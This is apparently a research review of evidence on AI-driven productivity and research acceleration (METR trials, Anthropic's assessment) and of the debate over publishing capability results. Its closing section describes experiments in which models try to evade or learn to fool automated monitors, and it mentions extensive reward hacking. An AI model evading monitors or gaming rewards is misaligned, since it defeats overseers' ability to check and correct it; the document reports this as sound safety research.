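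METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others did something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

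METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimate. That is likely, but it depends on whether the missing tasks would have gained more than the others, and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge such gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The developers' expectations therefore had some predictive value, although even these tasks gained only modestly.

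Summaries of the follow-up differ in how much they claim. The February report called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. METR's progress report for the same period made a stronger claim, that the data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, wrongly described the original group's result as essentially unchanged, though it had gone from a 19% increase in time to an 18% decrease.

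### Two models on one task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which no one had to give up AI. Participants all had to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

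METR's pilot is more direct evidence than a benchmark score that a better model helps people work faster. Participants could not choose easier tasks or avoid one of the conditions. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI. METR also published it as an unpolished research note.

Speeding up code resembles a benchmark task because a script's running time is a clear score that anyone can check within minutes. Models are unusually strong at this kind of work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic internally tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast less than a year later.

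The figure of 1.8 also depends on when people stop making progress. If people using Opus 4.6 made most of the easy improvements within the first five hours, they would have gained little in the last three hours. People using a slightly better model could then match the final Opus 4.6 result hours earlier, even if their own final result was only slightly better.

### Research speed at Anthropic

METR's largest attempt to measure a real outcome is the assessment of Anthropic that led many forecasters to revise their dates. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, up to the end of October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased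 models.

METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to three times, applies only to well-specified tasks. The evidence for it varies a lot in quality:

| Evidence | What it indicated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 |
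| The same index with all developers' models | 1.4 times as fast | Unclear why it is lower |
| Interviews | Researchers try many more ideas, but one named hiring as the biggest factor | No agreement on how much AI contributed |
| Informal staff polls | People feel about 12 times faster at their own work | METR calls this very loose evidence |
| Internal measures of training and algorithms | Redacted | Outsiders cannot check them |

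The index includes models that Anthropic used internally but had not released, and dates them by when most employees got access. These models matter because, as Mowshowitz points out, the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump with no lasting change in the speed of progress.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects multiply, AI's share of a doubling is a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project calculated. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

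Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The key evidence it removed included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers speed up, which is plausible, since they could use the details of bottlenecks to decide what to fix. But without it, the public evidence for the estimate is mostly the index, which alone is compatible with almost no acceleration.

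According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

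Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which is important here because the outcome in METR's assessment is itself largely a set of benchmark scores. The assessment is good evidence that using AI helps a company produce models with better scores, but much weaker evidence that better scores lead to faster work elsewhere. Benchmark scores and results at work are unusually closely related for an AI company, because its work is to make better models.

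### Why passing a test may not save time

The 12-fold speedup in Anthropic's staff polls and the twofold speedup in METR's estimate can both be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, an experiment may take an afternoon to write instead of two days but still have to wait for a training run. If AI made 55% of the work of improving a model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 45% of the old time plus a twelfth of 55%, or about half. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would be only 2.2 times as fast.

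Epoch AI asked in a 2025 essay why AI had not automated more work if the best model had a time horizon of an hour and most emails take much less time than that to write. One answer is that the horizon applies to software tasks. The best systems of the time succeeded on only a little over 40% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, which typically took people about two minutes each.

Another answer is reliability. On the essay's curve, making a task a quarter as long raises the odds of success fourfold. Going from 50% to 99% success raises the odds 99-fold, so a one-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to less than a minute at 99%. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would shrink to about 16 minutes. These are rough extrapolations, but they show how much a headline horizon can overstate the length of tasks that people can leave unchecked.

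The essay's third answer, which explains the most about email, is that jobs consist of tasks that are hard to separate. An AI can write a polite reply to a job offer, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or is free on Tuesday. To follow up on a project, it needs a record of what two people agreed over lunch. Supplying all this context might mean recording conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. A benchmark task has to contain everything an agent needs, so it leaves out the work of knowing or finding out what other people want.

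Quality standards and review time matter too. In projects from the 2025 trial, METR found that agent code could pass a project's tests and still lack documentation and tests of its own. A developer who knows the code may need almost as long to find and fix such faults as to write the change. This probably explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a time horizon of about an hour and still save the trial's developers no time.

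Reviewing can also slow down a whole team. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data come from ordinary work, not an experiment, so other changes at these companies may have contributed.

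Finally, people change what they do once they have AI. METR distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work. A programmer might spend 30 hours a week on difficult design and 10 on small scripts, and get an AI that makes writing scripts five times as fast. The same work now takes 32 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If the programmer instead spends 20 hours on each, the week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI (20 for design and 100 for scripts), so the speed-up on the new mix of tasks is threefold. But the programmer has done less design, and many of the extra scripts may be worth little.

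A survey of 349 technical workers fits this pattern (METR, 2026). Their median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to two times as valuable. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way and the developers in it mistakenly thought AI was making them faster. The survey covered different people, who may really have gained, but such estimates need checking against measured results.

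### Surges or a rising tide

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts two ways AI could become good at a type of work. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from almost always failing at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years, as METR's results suggest. In a "rising tide", AI improves more evenly across many tasks, which gives workers more warning.

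How quickly agents go from rarely completing tasks of a given length to usually completing them depends largely on the slope of the success curve. With GPT-5's slope, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% after about eight doublings of the time horizon, which takes four and a half years at seven months per doubling, or under two and a half at 3.6 months. If the slope were half as steep, it would take twice as long.

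The MIT researchers tested AI on thousands of real-world tasks and found fast but smoother progress, which suggests that sudden surges in ability are the exception. This is a good reason not to apply the shape of METR's curve to the whole economy. The finding is less reassuring for individual workers, because average performance across many tasks can rise smoothly even if AI improves suddenly at each task at a different time. Better performance is also only the first step, since employers still have to adopt the tools and reorganise work around them.

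### What has changed at work

The amount of code has grown along with benchmark scores. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, Tom's Hardware reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity, according to METR's list of research notes (*Notas de investigación*).

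Speed on well-defined technical work has probably also risen with benchmark scores. The fixed-task pilot is the most direct evidence for this, and the change between METR's two developer trials points the same way. Developers' refusal to work without AI also suggests that it speeds them up, though some may just find the work more pleasant with it.

AI's ability to work independently has lagged behind. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers with a clear no, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Hong reported in November that the models at the top of Epoch's index also failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees. A company can therefore use AI to speed up its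 research considerably while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

There is less evidence about whether organisations get more of what they ultimately want, such as better products or sounder research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mostly leave out the choice of research ideas. It recommends that AI companies record how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing instead of staff, and how often AI's mistakes get past human review. Companies already hold much of this information but may be reluctant to publish it, for the commercial reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions.

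## Whether safety organisations should publish capability results

AI companies often withhold evidence about their models because competitors could use it. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks think safety organisations should also withhold capability results, because publishing them could speed up the technology these organisations are trying to make safe. This dispute began before METR published its time horizon chart, which is now at the centre of it.

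### The argument in 2023

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, published a description of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the team should eventually share much more.

Christiano worried mainly that people would underestimate AI. A developer might then protect a model too lightly against theft, or wrongly assume that it couldn't tell a test from real use. He expected evidence of dangerous abilities to influence governments more than investors, whose decisions also depend on hardware, talent and customer demand. People who build models already have a good sense of what their models can do, so published results would mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was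 that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

He also argued that faster progress on agents might do no harm, partly because agents work in steps that people can read, and partly because investment now would use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, when a day would be worth about twice as much for safety work, so the loss and the gain would cancel out.

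A commenter on Christiano's post supported sharing but disputed that better agents help safety. The commenter expected developers to train agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than readable steps. This is closer to what happened. METR wrote in January 2026 that developers train models extensively on tasks with automatically checked answers. Christiano had also thought that agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but METR has since found a lot of it. His case for informing outsiders has held up better, and it doesn't depend on agents being safe.

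### What outsiders gain

Companies choose which scores to put in their launch posts, so outsiders need some evidence from people who aren't selling a model. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay whose author built one of METR's tasks, doubts that the public learns much from the time horizon chart, since many people use AI every day and can see what it does. But the essay concedes that most people's impressions are about six months old, and at METR's latest doubling time, horizons triple in six months. Chatting with a model also reveals little about how well an agent handles a task that takes people days.

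Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, including mistakes in criticism. The post *How to game the METR plot* suggested that the link between how long a task takes humans and how often AI succeeds at it looked convincing only for tasks of under a minute. A reader downloaded METR's public data, removed the shortest tasks and fitted the line again. Success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, almost the same as the original 7.2, although the remaining points were more scattered. The post's author accepted the correction. Other readers who wanted to test newer models the same way had to ask METR to update the data.

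### Has any decision depended on a result?

Some safety researchers wanted test results to trigger action. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that whenever one leading developer found a sufficiently dangerous ability, all of them should pause certain work until they had analysed the ability and taken precautions. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed looser safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, points out that commitments to act once a model reaches a certain ability depend on accurate tests.

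Governments do read the results, in reports such as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarised the science for policymakers and had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report used METR's 80% horizon to project that agents could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. It also repeated METR's caveats about its tasks and warned that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

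The report's projection is weak because it assumes a doubling time of seven months, although METR had published a figure of 131 days for recent models the month before. Starting from half an hour in late 2025, the 80% horizon reaches eight hours in early 2028 at the slower rate and in spring 2027 at the faster one. A report with so many reviewers will usually lag behind its sources. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so it is hard to trace any decision back to METR's numbers.

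METR's work has reached the US government indirectly, through the "AI 2027" forecast. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, the forecast's audience included the US Vice President. That is evidence of attention, but it doesn't show that any policy changed.

The UK provides a clearer case. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, and the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). Two ministers then cited AISI's testing in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting, and urged companies to get a basic security certificate and join a free warning service.

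In their letter, the ministers told businesses that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. They did not explain what was doubling. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* specifies that its estimates are for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, so the ministers may have had a newer figure or rounded down. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

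AISI's tests probably made the letter more urgent. But Anthropic had announced the model a week earlier, so the ministers might have written anyway. They recommended the same steps the government already recommended against ordinary attacks.

Companies provide better examples of decisions that depended on results. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners after testing showed that it could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic said that its formal safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the restriction.

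That framework has a separate threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if, by automating research, it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic used to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold by testing it on a set of research tasks, since a model that failed them was unlikely to be capable enough. Mythos Preview did too well on the tasks for Anthropic to rule this out, and Anthropic did not use them in its decision.

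Anthropic's safety officer judged from employees' experience that the model wasn't close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic later cleared Claude Opus 5 partly because it judged that this model, too, wasn't close to replacing its research staff.

A public benchmark influenced what Anthropic checked. The company tracks its models' progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it could build because Epoch had published the method and data on hundreds of models. Mythos Preview's gains on this index were above the previous trend, so Anthropic had to work out whether AI had caused the speed-up, and it concluded that other factors had.

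These cases are good evidence for testing models but weaker evidence for publishing the results. Anthropic acted on its own tests, and ministers can read AISI's findings in private. None of the decisions depended on METR's time horizon. Publication matters more to people who can't see results privately, such as the forecasters who changed their dates and the businesses that received the ministers' letter.

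### Did the chart bring in money?

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that the chart mostly helps AI companies, their suppliers and their investors. It cites Sequoia's essay for founders and an article in The Atlantic that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble. It also argues that the chart probably increased funding for AI, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another.

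Investors clearly cite the chart, but that doesn't show that they spent more because of it. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the chart influenced major investments, but its author admits to not having been in any boardrooms.

The timing also makes a large effect less likely. Bengio and colleagues mention OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure and Meta's plan to spend $65 billion, both announced in January 2025, two months before METR released the chart. They also report that scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power, informed major investment decisions. The chart may have helped some start-ups raise money, but the boom can be explained without it.

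There is little public evidence that companies treat the time horizon as a target. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores" but gives no example. Baack and colleagues did not find the time horizon among the 15 benchmarks companies mentioned most in their 2025 launch announcements, though METR usually publishes a model's horizon too late for the announcement to include it.

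The danger of supplying training material is better documented, since models have memorised answers from public benchmarks. METR also notes that companies can train models on any task that a program can grade. METR would therefore need tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on to avoid overestimating how useful models are, which is hard. However, companies already have commercial reasons to train on long software tasks, so the chart probably adds little incentive.

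### The comparison with Moore's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* quotes him as calling this "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000. Chip companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly, so they all invested enough to keep up. According to the essay, METR's chart can work the same way as long as companies believe that everyone else will keep to the trend, even if no company trains on the tasks or tries to raise its score.

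The fullest reply to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* objects that the chart came out too late to affect any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is correct. Six years of exponential growth happened before the chart came out, and the faster growth that began with reasoning models in 2024 had also started by then. But the objection doesn't cover later models, whose developers had all seen the trend.

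The reply also argues that scaling laws don't depend on anyone's will, which makes AI progress more like physics than like Moore's law. This is only half right, because a scaling law can predict what a given amount of computing power will achieve, but people decide how much to buy. Bengio and colleagues add that these laws are patterns in past data and could break down.

A better objection is that a time horizon is hard to plan around. A chipmaker that aims for twice as many components knows roughly what its engineers and suppliers have to deliver, but an AI company can't work out how to train a model from the goal of a 50-hour horizon. METR's estimates for the strongest models are also too uncertain for a company to tell whether it is on schedule. The chart may still raise expectations, but it probably has less effect on AI than Moore's law had on chips.

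### Ways to publish less

Safety organisations can publish some things and withhold others:

| Policy | Example | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tasks private | Most of METR's suite | Companies can't easily train on them | Outsiders can't find faulty tasks |
| Delay the results | AISI's first trends report | Officials and developers can prepare first | The figures go out of date |
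| Withhold transcripts and agent designs too | METR's predecessor in 2023 | Others can't copy the agents | Others can't repeat the test |
| Measure safeguards instead | METR's tests of monitoring | The results point to a safety improvement | They reveal less about what models can do |

Private tasks help only if companies can't see them either. Bengio and colleagues say FrontierMath's problems are unpublished so that models can't see them in advance, but OpenAI had access to most of them. Secrecy also makes tasks harder to audit. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because it had the problems and their tests, but nobody outside METR can check its private tasks in the same way. Releasing a sample, or letting a trusted outsider inspect the rest, would solve part of this problem.

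AISI started testing models in November 2023 but did not publish a trend analysis until its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Officials did not have to wait for the report, because AISI's findings feed into its daily work with AI companies and national security bodies, and help developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). But when models improve this fast, delay leaves published results out of date. Two new models had exceeded AISI's February 2026 trend by the time it published the estimate. If time horizons double every four months, the best figure published after a four-month delay is about half the current one.

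Withholding transcripts and agent designs made more sense in 2023, when few people knew how to build a good agent. Companies now sell their own agents, so they probably have less to learn from an evaluator's. Withholding these details or delaying publication does little to limit investment, because investors cite the trend rather than the technical details.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* favours tests of safeguards, such as how well one AI model can monitor another. Publishing such scores implies that developers should make their models easier to monitor. METR described several such experiments in its progress report for autumn 2025. In one, a model solved a PhD-level science problem while trying to convince an automated monitor that it was working in a different field. When the model needed to reason, monitors that could read its reasoning were highly effective, because it nearly always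 wrote down its plan to evade them. METR also published a dataset of behaviours that undermine tests, and AISI has used it to compare monitors.

Tests of safeguards can't replace tests of general ability. METR found that models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors, so a safeguard that works today may fail against a more capable model. A company that trained its models to do well on monitoring tests could also end up with models that hide their misbehaviour better. In another METR experiment, a small model trained against a much larger monitor learned to fool it.

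The essay recommends only that safety organisations shift effort towards this kind of work, which METR already does alongside measuring time horizons. For general ability, the best-supported policy is to publish the trend and its uncertainty promptly but keep most tasks private. Training on leaked tasks has damaged benchmarks, but nobody has shown that publishing a trend increased spending on AI.
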